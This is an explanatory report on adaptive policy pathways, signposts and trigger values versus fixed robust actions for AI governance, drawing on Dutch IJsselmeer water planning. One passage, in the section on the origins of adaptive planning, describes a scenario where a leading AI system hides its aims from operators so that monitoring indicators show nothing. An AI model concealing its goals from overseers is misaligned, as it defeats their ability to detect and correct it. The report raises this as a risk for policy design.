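# Adaptive pathways and trigger-based policies in AI governance, compared with fixed robust actions

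## Two ways to prepare for an uncertain AI future

Policymakers can prepare for an uncertain future with an adaptive plan, which combines actions to take now, indicators to watch, and responses agreed in advance in case those indicators reach set values. Dutch water planners have developed this approach most fully, because they must decide on flood protection and freshwater supply without knowing how the climate or the economy will change. In AI governance, examples include company promises to add safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things, and proposals that governments draft powers and train staff before they need them. The main alternative is to take a fixed robust action, one that performs acceptably in most or all of the futures under consideration, and plan no later changes.

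Suppose a government must decide whether developers need a licence before they release their most capable AI models. A sensible rule depends on how fast those models improve, and the government's own advisers may decline to predict that. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of planning scenarios for British departments, describes three trajectories without assigning them probabilities. In the slowest, AI systems in 2030 outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the middle one, they match most people at most cognitive tasks, and in the fastest, they outperform experts at virtually all of them.

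Recent trends still leave a wide range of possible futures. A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of a software task (in skilled human time) that an AI system completes about half the time. The Government Office for Science puts it at 12 hours in February 2026 and cites research in which it doubles roughly every seven months. METR, the group that makes the measurements, gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Over two years, which is not long for a law to pass and take effect, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 130 hours at the slower rate, a little over three working weeks. At the faster rate, it would grow to about 1,200 hours, or seven months of full-time work. A law drafted for one of these outcomes would be poorly suited to the other.

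### What makes the uncertainty deep

Planners call this condition deep uncertainty. *Adapt or Perish* (Walker, 2015) defines it as a situation in which experts cannot say, or the people involved dispute, how the system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and the licensing case has all three. Experts disagree about whether licences would make AI safer or would push development towards countries and downloadable models that the law cannot reach. There are no agreed probabilities for the three trajectories. A finance ministry and a security service may also value an outcome with slower growth and fewer cyberattacks differently.

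In *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot (2016) identify another difficulty, which is that people make decisions over time and in interaction with the system, so no one can judge a decision apart from those that follow it. For example, a licensing rule would change what developers build, which would in turn change the next rule. The British scenarios deliberately leave out this feedback by assuming no intervention by the UK government, so that departments can test policies against them.

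Walker also sorts uncertainty into levels. At Level 3, a planner can list several plausible futures but cannot assign probabilities to them. At Level 4, the planner knows only that the future is unknown. Walker calls only Level 4 "deep" uncertainty, although a lack of probabilities is enough to meet his own definition, so Level 3 should qualify too. The distinction is still useful because scenario exercises work best at Level 3. Anyone who prepares for AI with five scenarios assumes that the real future will look something like one of them or a mixture of them.

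### Static and dynamic robustness

The government could write three kinds of plan for its licensing problem. The first is to pick the most likely future and optimise for it. For example, the government might choose the middle trajectory and require licences from the few firms that can afford the largest training runs, with a review every year. This rule would fit if the forecast held. But in Open Frontier, one of the British scenarios, progress slows while freely downloadable models nearly catch up with proprietary ones, many companies and countries supply them, and misuse spreads. Licences for a few large firms would then cover the wrong developers. In another scenario, Take-Off, AI systems automate AI research itself, and an annual review could come after the events it was meant to prevent.

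A fixed robust action avoids betting on one trajectory. For example, the government might leave licensing alone and hire a team able to evaluate AI models, reasoning that such a team would be useful in every trajectory. This would be worthwhile but insufficient, because in the Take-Off trajectory the evaluators could identify a dangerous model but have no power to stop its release.

With an adaptive plan, the government hires the same evaluators and also passes a law that creates the licensing power but leaves it dormant. The government names the test results to watch and commits to activating the power when those results reach a stated level. The indicator being watched is called a signpost, and the value that starts the response is called a trigger. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) illustrates a signpost with the example of an outdoor dinner. The host learns from a morning forecast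 of evening rain that an assumption behind the plan may fail, while there is still time to move the table indoors.

Walker, Haasnoot and Kwakkel (2013), in a review also titled *Adapt or Perish*, describe four responses to deep uncertainty. Resistance means planning for the worst case, for instance by licensing every large model today as though Take-Off were certain. Resilience means making sure the system recovers quickly whatever happens. Static robustness means reducing vulnerability "in the largest possible range of conditions", and dynamic robustness means planning to change over time in case conditions change. A fixed robust action is meant to achieve static robustness, so the same action has to be good enough in every future. An adaptive plan is meant to achieve dynamic robustness by keeping the same objective while letting the actions differ from one future to another.

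Adaptive and fixed policies are less distinct than the labels suggest. Adaptive plans contain fixed actions. In Walker's procedure, planners first strengthen the basic plan against foreseeable failures, which he describes as raising its static robustness, and only then add signposts and triggers. Fixed policies also change. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) points out that policymakers usually respond to a surprise by adapting their plans ad hoc. So in practice the licensing government is often choosing between changes it has prepared and changes it will improvise under pressure. Preparation is worthwhile only if it works better than improvisation, which is a harder test than outperforming a policy that nobody ever revises.

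Walker argues that static plans are likely to fail if the future differs from those the planners imagined. This is right about actions tailored to particular scenarios, but it is a weaker objection to general-purpose capacity, since a team of good evaluators may be useful in a future that no planner foresaw. Adaptive planners depend on imagination too, because they can only set a signpost for a change they have thought of. Walker's remedy is a standing provision to reassess the whole plan when monitoring shows that it can no longer reach its goals. That helps if the failure is visible and slow enough to leave time for a new plan.

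### Choosing actions that suit every scenario

AI policy researchers already search for fixed robust actions. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used this approach to produce the twenty recommendations in *AI Preparedness*. CFG staff had earlier written five scenarios for advanced AI. In Plateau, progress levels off. In Big AI, a few dominant firms control the technology, and in Arms Race, the United States and China compete over it. In Diplomacy, a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to negotiate. In Takeoff, AI systems automate their own development.

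The staff then compiled a longlist of more than forty policy options for Europe, mostly from their own previous research, and seven team members assessed each option independently. They scored urgency, political tractability and difficulty of implementation from 1 to 3. To assess robustness, they noted the scenarios in which an option would be particularly valuable and any in which it could do harm. They also stated their overall confidence in each option, and each voted for a top ten. CFG kept the twenty options that performed strongly across scenarios, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many votes.

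Most of the resulting actions lay foundations, such as better-paid AI experts in government, faster permits for data centres, AI-powered cyber defence, safety research and a unified capital market. The reasoning is strongest for hiring experts. CFG rates this essential in Takeoff and Arms Race, where governments must judge risks and act decisively, vital in Diplomacy for designing verification, important in Big AI for regulating dominant firms, and still valuable in Plateau. Timing is also a good reason to hire early, because governments cannot build this capacity quickly enough once rapid progress has begun. Waiting for a trigger before hiring would therefore be too late. CFG gave six of the twenty actions its top urgency rating because delay would make them much less effective or close off later choices.

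The evaluators assessed robustness using expert judgement, without a quantitative model, as CFG acknowledges. The evaluators, the scenarios and most of the options came from the same organisation, so a blind spot in one could easily recur in the others. CFG presents its twenty options as performing well across all five futures, but its methodology sets a looser standard for inclusion, requiring a meaningful contribution across "multiple AI futures, not only in a single scenario". CFG flagged an option as potentially controversial, but did not automatically reject it, if three or more evaluators saw serious downsides in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on which future arrived.

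The evaluation also leaves out interactions between options. The evaluators scored each option separately, and CFG says that its framework does not capture how one option's value depends on whether others go ahead. CFG also warns readers against picking from the list, because the recommendations work as a system and partial implementation risks failure. Nobody, however, tested the whole portfolio that CFG recommends in any of the five scenarios.

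CFG notes that the same intervention "can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another". This matters for the choice between fixed and adaptive plans because a search for options that do well in every future will tend to drop such interventions, and CFG says it prioritized robust, tractable measures over highly scenario-specific ones. An emergency power to halt the training of new models is one example. It might be the most valuable law in Takeoff but needlessly slow the economy in Plateau, so it would score badly as a fixed action. It could be worth having in both scenarios as a conditional action that applies only if certain signs appear.

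CFG's list includes several conditions of this kind, even though the method does not provide for them. CFG recommends promoting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a global safety baseline, and adds that in Takeoff the code may need "more stringent measures as capabilities accelerate". It suggests raising the computing threshold above which the rules apply as models grow, and having experts review the requirements every quarter. It also wants Europe to build tools for verifying international agreements while the stakes are low, so that they are ready if the situation changes. Each of these is part of an adaptive plan, but CFG does not specify which measurement would show that capabilities had accelerated enough, or who would then have to do what.

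### Asking which future is arriving

The Government Office for Science published its scenarios on 15 June 2026, replacing a set it had developed in 2023. It built them from six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Like CFG, it encourages departments to test policies against every scenario and look for those that hold up. It goes further than CFG by also asking departments "How would we know whether we're moving towards 1 or other of these futures?" and what they would need to measure and monitor.

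Capability alone is a poor guide to which licensing rules a government needs. The Government Office for Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2, largely because in Open Frontier anyone can get capable models and attackers outpace defenders. A government that watched only test results for the best models would see the same readings in both scenarios, even though they call for quite different rules. It would also have to track the spread of downloadable models and the record of attacks.

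The Government Office for Science asks what to measure, but an adaptive plan also needs trigger values and assigned responses. It leaves those to departments, which is reasonable in a document meant to serve all of them. The one departmental application it describes, by the Department of Health and Social Care, did not take up the monitoring question. The department treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption, chose three of the five scenarios to match, and used them to find weaknesses in its strategies and identify actions that hold up across several futures. One case proves little about how other departments will behave, but the appeal of robust actions is easy to see, because a list of them is finished when the workshop ends, while a monitoring scheme needs an owner, a budget and someone willing to act on an unwelcome result years later.

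### Where the adaptive idea came from

The idea of adaptive policy predates AI. Haasnoot and colleagues trace it to the American philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1927 that policies should be treated as experiments, so that people keep learning from experience and adjusting. Operational researchers later put the idea in a form that people could use for calculations.

Gupta and Rosenhead (1968) studied long investment programmes, in which a firm commits to one project after another over many years and the scheme that looks best at the start may turn out badly. Their advice was to choose early, irreversible steps that keep open as many good schemes as possible. Jonathan Rosenhead's robustness score, as set out in *Robustness Analysis*, turns this into a ratio:

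robustness of a first step = acceptable end options it leaves open ÷ all acceptable end options

Suppose our government thinks ten different licensing regimes would be acceptable in 2030. Setting up a public evaluation office now would keep nine of them available, while signing a long contract that hands all testing to the developers would keep three. On Rosenhead's measure, the office scores 0.9 and the contract 0.3. The measure treats every acceptable option as equally good and ignores the cost of keeping it available, but it gives a lower score to actions that shut off later choices, which planners call lock-in. Scoring by scenario can miss this problem, because an action may perform acceptably in all five scenarios and still cause lock-in.

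David Collingridge, a sociologist of technology, explained why this matters so much for new inventions. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, in a passage reproduced in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, he observed that when a technology is new and society could still control it, people know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". As Haasnoot and colleagues summarise it, his answer was to favour decisions that are easy to correct, monitor effects extensively and stay flexible. A dormant licensing power fits this approach because it makes it easier to act late.

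Signposts came into adaptive planning through the US Army. At the end of the Cold War, its planners were trying to think thirty years ahead by extrapolating trends, just as those trends stopped being informative. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a report from the research institute RAND, proposed starting instead from the assumptions behind an existing plan. Planners identify the important assumptions, work out which could fail within the planning period, and define signposts that would reveal the failure. They then define shaping actions, to protect an assumption or bring about its failure, and hedging actions, to prepare in case it fails anyway. The main idea was to do what needs doing now and watch for changes that will resolve the uncertainty.

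RAND carried the method into civilian policy with a study of Dutch aviation. In *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997), planners separate actions to take at once from those to defer until they know more, and attach triggers to their contingency plans. They also set limits beyond which the analysis behind the policy no longer holds and must be redone. Walker, Rahman and Cave generalised the approach in *Adaptive policies, policy analysis, and policy-making* (2001), and it became known as Adaptive Policymaking. They argued that when many futures are plausible, it may be impossible to construct a single static policy that performs well in all of them, so planners should provide for change from the outset. In 2013 Haasnoot and colleagues combined Adaptive Policymaking with maps of possible sequences of actions to produce the Dutch method, dynamic adaptive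 policy pathways.

This whole line of work assumes that new information is likely to resolve the uncertainties over time, as Walker and colleagues state explicitly. That is a fair expectation for sea levels, but for AI it may fail in the cases that matter most. In the British Take-Off scenario, the leading system hides its aims from its operators, incidents look isolated and fixes appear to work, so the people watching the indicators would see nothing to trigger a response. Dewar and colleagues, writing for soldiers who expected an enemy to deceive them, had already called this the fundamental challenge in defining signposts. The signs must be unambiguous and must not come from a deliberate attempt to mislead.

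They also acknowledged that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method like theirs works, and that following one plan for years cannot prove it either unless a competing plan runs alongside. Governments cannot run two AI policies in parallel and compare the results, so they have to rely on models, simulations and the record of adaptive plans in other fields. From these they must judge when a commitment to watch and respond will protect them better than a fixed action that is acceptable in every scenario. They must also work out what that protection requires of the indicators, the prepared responses and the people who promised to act.

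## How a pathways plan is built

Dutch planners begin a pathways plan by asking how long each available action would keep working. They then arrange the actions in sequences, so that another is ready when one fails. Haasnoot and colleagues divide their method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways (DAPP), into eight design steps, followed by implementation and monitoring. They tried it on the IJsselmeer, the largest lake in the Netherlands.

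### Tipping points and sell-by dates

In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010) examined how much change the existing Dutch strategies for flood defence, drinking water and the port of Rotterdam could each absorb before they stopped meeting their objectives. They called this limit an adaptation tipping point. Climate studies usually start with a scenario and work forward to its effects, but Kwadijk and colleagues started with the strategies and worked back to the conditions under which they would fail. They found that climate change was more likely to threaten the freshwater supply in the west of the country than to cause flooding there, which helps in deciding what to work on first.

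A tipping point is a condition, and a sell-by date is when that condition is met. Suppose a drainage sluice works until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. In the scenarios that Haasnoot and colleagues used for the Netherlands, the sea rises by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100. If the rise is steady and starts in 2010, the sluice fails in about 2063 in the high scenario. In the low scenario it lasts until about 2139, assuming the same rate continues. These sell-by dates are 76 years apart, and new climate projections would move them without changing the 50-centimetre tipping point.

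Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024) recall in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, their review of 238 papers, that a new generation of Dutch climate scenarios had forced changes to regulations and existing plans. Adaptive pathways originally appealed to planners because the method depended less on any particular set of scenarios.

Sell-by dates also vary within a scenario, because wet and dry years can come in different orders. Planners with a fast enough computer model run each action through many simulated futures, year by year, and record when it first fails in each. They usually put the median date on the map. Haasnoot and colleagues say that the date only has to be roughly right, for example 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

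Whether that is good enough depends on the lead time of the next action. If the action takes 15 years to prepare and build, planners who want it ready for the earliest case must start in year 25, though they may not need it for another 35 years. In *Designing Adaptive Policy Pathways for Sustainable Water Management under Uncertainty*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and Walker (2012) found the range so wide for some actions that deciding when to start was difficult.

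### Reading a pathways map

A pathways map looks like a metro map on which time runs from left to right. Each line is an action. A transfer station marks a point where planners can change to another action, and a terminal marks the tipping point where a line ends.

Haasnoot and colleagues give an example with a current policy and four alternatives, actions A to D. The current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, so planners must switch to one of these actions. Actions A and D would each meet the targets for the next hundred years in every climate scenario. Action B would meet them for only about five years, after which planners would have to switch to A, C or D. Action C would meet them for the full hundred years in every scenario except Scenario X, where planners would have to switch to A, B or D.

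Every route on the map meets the minimum target, so planners use a scorecard to compare the routes' costs and side effects. A and D are fixed robust actions, and if either is cheap and harmless, there is no reason to plan anything more complicated. Action C becomes attractive if it costs much less. Planners would then be relying on Scenario X not happening, but they could switch to another action if it did, as long as they recognised it in time and the transfer was still open. Action B gives planners about five years, which could be worth the cost if observation during that time would show whether Scenario X was coming. Otherwise it mostly adds the cost of a second change.

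### The design steps at the IJsselmeer

The IJsselmeer is a lake separated from the sea by a dam, the Afsluitdijk. A branch of the Rhine fills it with fresh water, which supplies large parts of the Netherlands in dry periods. Haasnoot and colleagues simplified the case heavily and offer it only as an illustration, but it shows the inputs and outputs of each step.

First, planners describe the system, its constraints and the main uncertainties, and define success with measurable targets. For the lake, success meant no floods for the next hundred years, no harm to nature, and water shortages no more often than now, about once in ten years.

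The second step compares this definition with the present and with futures in which the government does nothing new. This produces a list of gaps and of developments that could help or hurt. In the Dutch scenarios, the population could fall from 16 million to 12 million by 2100 or rise to 24 million, and summer rainfall could increase slightly or drop by 19%. The main gap was that people would want more water from the lake in summers when the Rhine brought less.

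In the third step, planners collect actions that might close the gaps. Haasnoot and colleagues listed two actions against flooding and ten for the freshwater supply. Some of the ten would store more water or use more of what the lake holds, and others would reduce demand.

The fourth step is to estimate what each action would achieve in each scenario, discard the ineffective ones and give each of the rest a sell-by date. Nobody had a fast simulation model of the lower Rhine delta, so Haasnoot and colleagues relied on expert judgement, earlier studies and preliminary model results, and assumed that climate and society would change at a steady rate. They estimated that the current plan would suffice for about 30 years, and that improving the existing system would add about ten more years. The table shows six of the larger changes.

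| Freshwater action | Estimated sell-by date | Possible if pumps hold the lake at its present level? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the lake by 0.1 m | 2050–2060 | No |
| Use water more efficiently in the regions | 2050–2070 | Yes |
| Let the lake fall by 0.6 m in dry periods | 2060–2070 | Yes |
| Raise the lake by 0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | No |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 m in spring | After 2100 | No |
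| Switch to crops that tolerate drought or salt | After 2100 | Yes |

The last column reflects a choice about flood protection. As the sea rises, the Dutch could let the lake rise with it and build higher dikes, so that surplus water still drains out by gravity. Or they could keep the lake at its present level and install large pumps. Choosing the pumps would rule out raising the lake to store extra summer water. Planners who compared the two measures only on flood safety would miss this, because the harm would be to farmers, several decades later.

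In the fifth step, planners connect the actions into pathways, leaving out sequences that make no sense, and draw the map. For example, Haasnoot and colleagues ruled out starting with the largest works, because these may prove unnecessary and the government can build them later. This is sensible for dikes, but it assumes the large action will still be available and there will be enough warning to complete it.

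A full map has too many routes to manage, so in the sixth step planners select two to four preferred pathways that reflect different values. At the lake, people who trust government control would manage water levels, people who put the environment first would change what farmers grow and where, and people who trust markets would rely on technology. All three groups could accept more efficient water use as a first step, which Haasnoot and colleagues call a socially robust action, and their pathways separate only later. Planners need to prepare for the decisions at the points where the preferred pathways separate.

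### Actions for now and actions for later

In the seventh step, planners identify what could push a preferred pathway off course and attach signposts, triggers and prepared responses to the pathway. The types of action come from Adaptive Policymaking, and the government in our example, which is considering licences for AI developers, could use all of them.

The government would take four types of action at the start. A mitigating action reduces a likely harm from the plan. For example, if paperwork would burden small developers, the government could help them with their applications. A hedging action reduces or spreads an uncertain harm. If developers might move abroad, the government could agree with neighbouring countries to apply the same rules. Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Planning*, distinguish these two types by whether the vulnerability is certain or uncertain.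 A seizing action takes advantage of a likely opportunity, for instance by collecting the results of safety tests that developers already run. A shaping action tries to make success more likely, for instance by funding research into better tests.

The other types of action begin only after a trigger. A defensive action protects the plan without changing it, as when the government publishes clearer guidance after developers misread the rules. A corrective action adjusts the plan, for example by lowering the size at which a model needs a licence once smaller models can do the same things as larger ones. A capitalizing action uses an opportunity to improve results, such as testing many more models once automated tests become cheap. In a reassessment, planners start again from the beginning because the assumptions behind the plan have clearly failed or the goals have changed.

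A corrective action is easily confused with a reassessment, but it changes only part of the plan, whereas a reassessment produces a new one. For example, lowering a licensing threshold takes one regulation, which officials can draft in advance. If licensing itself no longer works, they need a new plan, which nobody has prepared. A plan that calls for reassessment at every serious trigger is therefore little better than improvising.

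At the lake, the prepared responses included subsidies for salt-tolerant crops, and shallow zones and islands to replace wildlife habitat that a higher lake would flood. One proposed signpost was the area of farmland and the crops grown on it, because these change slowly and are easy to measure.

The eighth step is to combine the earlier results into a plan for what to do now and what can wait. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the country might eventually need up to 1.5 metres of storage in the lake but would not have to raise the level before 2080. Their plan was to make the lake level more flexible and use water more efficiently in the meantime. To keep the larger options open, the government would restrict building outside the dikes and could fund crop research. It would also have designs ready for when change is cheaper or more popular, such as when a sluice needs replacing anyway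 or after a dry summer.

The last two steps are to carry out the first actions and to start monitoring. The remaining actions stay on hold until a trigger event occurs.

### What the Dutch government chose

The actual plan for the lake differs from the illustration. The Delta Programme's *Preferred strategy*, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water, keeps the average winter level unchanged until 2050 and leaves open a limited rise afterwards. A 2018 decree secures a 20-centimetre layer of water for summer supply by letting the level vary. According to the Delta Programme, pumps on the Afsluitdijk were to start operating alongside gravity drainage in late 2026.

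The Dutch are installing pumps but have kept the option of a higher lake. The two would conflict only if the government committed to holding the present level permanently, and it has committed to that only until 2050. The lock complexes in the dam are also due for replacement then, according to the programme's *Delta Decision for the IJsselmeer Area*, so engineers could build the new ones for a different level. Two actions can look incompatible on a pathways map when the conflict comes from a promise attached to one of them, and a time limit on the promise may be enough to remove the conflict.

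The government also revises the strategy on a schedule. *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, from the regional water authority HHNK, describes a second six-year review, which began in mid-2023 and forms the basis of the 2027 programme. By the time the revised strategy was due in September 2026, the Rhine had fallen to its lowest level in 80 years and the government had declared a water shortage (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The drought may have drawn more attention to the review, but it did not trigger it, because the review was already scheduled.

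### A pathways map for one AI objective

Researchers have started suggesting the same method for new technologies. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026) proposes using pathways to decide when to activate different rules for quantum technologies. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends DAPP for AI governance, combined with software that generates thousands of scenarios.

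The map below is a made-up example. Its objective, modeled on the Dutch target for water shortages, is to keep attackers who use AI from shutting down a hospital, power or water service for over a day more than once in ten years. A "capable" model here means one that could let an ordinary criminal group carry out such an attack.

| Action | Condition that ends it | Next action | What could close the transfer |
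|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary testing.** Developers let government evaluators test models before release and fix the problems they find. | A developer of a capable model refuses the tests or ignores the results. | Licences | The government has promised developers several years without new laws in return for cooperation. |
| **Licences.** Developers of the largest models need permission to release them. | A capable model becomes available outside the licensing system, for example as a free download from abroad. | Computing checks | The licensing law gives the regulator power over developers only. |
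| **Computing checks.** Data centres must identify customers who run large AI workloads and cut off attackers. | Attackers can run a capable model on computers they own. | Hardened services | Hospitals and utilities have signed long contracts for equipment that they cannot update. |
| **Hardened services.** Operators replace old software, keep offline backups and practise working by hand. | Attackers exploit new flaws faster than operators can repair or isolate their systems. | None: reassess the plan | – |

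The conditions would be the same in every scenario, but the sell-by dates would differ. In the British Open Frontier scenario, where capable models are free to download, licences could reach their sell-by date almost as soon as the law took effect. In Slow Burn, where security is much better, they might last for years. This is a reason to draft the computing checks at the same time as the licences, even though the checks may never be needed in one scenario.

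The last column lists ordinary decisions that officials could make for good reasons. For example, they might have to promise not to legislate in order to get any testing at all. Early regulation also risks lock-in. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations warns that the EU's AI Act may be premature and could lock institutions into a regulatory path that does not match how AI develops. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) likewise argues that the order of AI policies matters, because early interventions can set a course that later regulation struggles to correct. Both arguments support checking each first step against the transfers it might close, and putting an end date on any promise that closes one. They do not support waiting in general, since a voluntary scheme can also cause lock-in.

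### Where the method breaks down

Planners can't identify tipping points without a definition of success, and without tipping points they can't work out sell-by dates or draw the map. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague on purpose. In their own case, the current plan's sell-by date depended heavily on the target. Newer model results showed that the pathways they had drawn suited a much stricter standard than they had set, a shortage once in a hundred years. Under their actual standard of once in ten years, the current plan would last about 50 years instead of 30. AI policy rarely has a standard as precise as either. If a government says only that it wants AI to be "safe", no test result can show that voluntary testing has stopped working.

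If decision-makers have not agreed on a target, planners can draw the map for several possible targets and show how the dates change, which may also help decision-makers agree on one. Planners can also put the actions in order first and leave the thresholds ambiguous. The 2024 review by Haasnoot and colleagues describes this option for cases where people disagree about acceptable risk. Leaving the thresholds ambiguous keeps the discussion going, but the plan then has no trigger.

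*Adaptation pathways* (Werners et al., 2021) found that scholars disagree on whether a pathway needs a well-defined objective or can be a broad direction of change. A broad direction may be enough to set an agenda, but not for a plan meant to bind a government to act at a certain point.

A government can also respond to a tipping point by changing the objective. The *Technical Policy Briefing Notes* from PIK, a German climate research institute, describe this as an often overlooked strategy. It is sometimes the right one, for instance when the old target has become unreachable. But a government can also change the target to avoid acting. If it decides to tolerate two shortages a decade instead of one, every sell-by date moves later and nobody has to build anything. An adaptive plan should therefore say who may change the target and how publicly they must do so.

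According to the 2024 review, the method is unsuitable where there is little uncertainty or only one option. A pathways map also becomes hard to read when several objectives interact. In the IJsselmeer case, there were two objectives, which were manageable only because there were just two flood measures to consider.

A more serious problem for AI is that actions can alter the uncertainty they are meant to deal with. Planners estimate an action's sell-by date by testing it against a set of scenarios, which they usually treat as independent of the action. This is roughly true of sea-level rise, which a dike does not affect, but AI developers and attackers respond to policy. If licences apply above a certain amount of computing power, developers have a reason to build capable models with less, or to release them from another country. The licences would then help to make themselves ineffective.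 Their sell-by date would depend partly on how strict they were, so planners could not determine it from a scenario written in advance.

The signposts proposed in the Dutch paper include human reactions, such as farmers' own adaptation and changes in public attitudes. But according to the 2024 review, pathways studies often take the perspective of a single planner acting for everyone, while in reality many parties with different values act at once. Planners could write these parties' reactions into the scenarios, and the software proposed on LessWrong might help, but a model of how AI companies respond to regulation would have far less evidence behind it than a model of a river. Redrawing the map after each major action, using what developers actually did, would be more realistic.

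Finally, a sequence is useful only if its actions fail one at a time. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that AI policymakers borrow from adaptive environmental management, but warns that an AI system's behaviour may change abruptly and quickly affect other systems connected to it. On the illustrative map, the release of a free, capable model that runs on an ordinary office computer could cause voluntary testing, licences and computing checks to stop meeting the objective in the same week. That would leave only hardened services, which have the longest lead time, so the rule of leaving the largest works until last would be a mistake. A government that thinks such a release plausible should start hardening its hospitals and utilities now, and use triggers for the actions it can start quickly.

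## Choosing indicators and setting trigger values

A pathways map gives the condition that ends each action, but officials who wait for that condition will often be too late to prepare the next action. On the illustrative map for AI attacks, licences stop working once a capable model is available as a free download. A government that only then starts drafting rules for data centres will have nothing to replace the licences for months, perhaps years. It needs a signpost that changes earlier and a trigger value that leaves enough time to respond.

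### What a signpost needs

A signpost should be relevant to a tipping point, so that a change in it means the current action is closer to failing. The change should stand out from ordinary variation and come early enough to leave time for the response. The signpost should also be hard to manipulate, because some people will gain from a higher or lower reading.

The most relevant signpost is often hard to measure. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, define how informative a signpost is as its relevance multiplied by its observability, which is how closely the readings follow the quantity of interest. For flood protection, the size of the once-in-a-century flood is highly relevant, but estimating it takes such a long record that the climate could change before anyone noticed. The once-in-ten-years flood is less relevant but easier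 to estimate. Averaging over a longer period involves a similar compromise, because it removes noise but delays the signal. For example, if the number of days with low river flow rises steadily, a 30-year average lags about 15 years behind the current level.

In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018) also consider whether a signpost will convince the people who must act on it and whether it fits the way their institutions make decisions. They distinguish environment signposts, which track outside forces such as sea level, from performance signposts, which track whether the plan is meeting its objective, such as flood damage. Environment signposts usually change earlier and with less noise, but performance signposts are more convincing because officials judge policies by results. The Delta Programme therefore monitors both.

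Neither set of criteria includes resistance to manipulation, which is understandable for indicators of natural conditions, such as river flow. But AI developers may lose money when a trigger starts a new rule, and they can influence the readings by choosing which models to submit for testing, when to submit them and how hard to try for the best results.

Planners can find candidate signposts by simulating how their plan might fail. Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016), in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, describe software that runs a plan through many futures and picks out the combinations of conditions in which the plan does badly. They use a fixed action to deal with an uncertain factor that contributes to every kind of failure, and they monitor a factor that contributes to only one kind and adapt the plan as it changes.

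Smits (2024), in *Using Robust Decision Making*, tried this approach on a wastewater plant in Helensville, New Zealand, that will eventually have to move as the sea rises. Each candidate signal was a set of conditions, scored on coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all simulated failures that occur under those conditions, and density is the share of cases under those conditions that are failures. A signal with low coverage misses failures, and one with low density raises false alarms. Smits did not account for timing, so the scores help identify reliable signals but don't show whether they come soon enough.

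### Which Rhine indicators change first

The best evidence on timing comes from the Rhine. Haasnoot, Schellekens and colleagues (2015), in *Transient scenarios for robust climate change adaptation illustrated for water management*, simulated the river's flow into the Netherlands from 2001 to 2100. They produced twenty records, differing only in natural variability, for each of three climates: no change, mild change and stronger change. An indicator gave a signal when its value in a record with climate change fell outside the range of the twenty records without it.

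The table gives the results for the stronger change.

| Indicator | First record to signal | Half the records | All the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average flow, July to October | 2003 | 2024 | 2036 |
| Days a year with flow below 1,200 m³/s | 2003 | 2029 | 2050 |
| How often the national drought committee would be active | 2049 | 2065 | 2079 |
| Once-in-ten-years low flow, from the past 30 years | 2020 | 2078 | 2096 |
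| Once-in-ten-years peak flow, from the past 30 years | 2016 | 2050 | Not by 2100 |

Average summer flow was the most useful of these indicators because every summer adds to the average, whereas a 30-year record contains only a few extreme lows. A signal from the once-in-ten-years low flow could even disappear later. The 2003 signals came two years into a gradual change, so they were probably due to chance. People living through only one future could not have told such signals from real ones.

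In the milder scenario, none of the low-flow indicators gave a signal by 2100 in at least half the records. Yet the existing flood protection at the IJsselmeer typically reached its tipping point after about 30 years in that scenario, compared with about 55 years without climate change. A higher sea leaves less time to drain the lake at low tide, and summer river flow is a poor guide to how much time is left for draining. Planners who had chosen the best drought indicator would usually have had no warning of this, so they would need to monitor sea level too.

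Haasnoot and colleagues also tested how people read the same data. They showed students and water professionals one record in 25-year steps and asked after each step whether they would act. Almost nobody would act after seeing the record to 2025 or 2050. Two peak flows then appeared before 2075, and everyone wanted to act immediately. No more peaks followed, and some participants concluded that they had invested too late or in the wrong thing. In a simulation game the team ran more than fifty times, even professionals who were preparing the national plan tended to wait for a flood before acting and then overlook drought. Players took floods as evidence of climate change, although large natural variation makes peak flows a poor guide to it.

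The choice of statistical test also matters. In their 2018 paper, Haasnoot and colleagues looked for a trend unlikely to arise by chance, using the conventional 5% significance level. Average summer flow gives a signal on that test around 2035 to 2045, at least a decade later than in the earlier study. The same river and much the same indicator can therefore produce quite different warning times, so a plan should specify the test along with the indicator.

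By 2018 the Delta Programme had ten experts watching for signals, but it had not set numerical triggers. The experts looked for a trend or a change in frequency. When they found signs that the sea might rise faster than the plan assumed, the programme commissioned more research and left the plan unchanged. This may have been sensible for decisions decades away, but it shows that deciding how to respond to a signal still takes considerable judgement, even in the country that developed the method.

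### False alarms and misses

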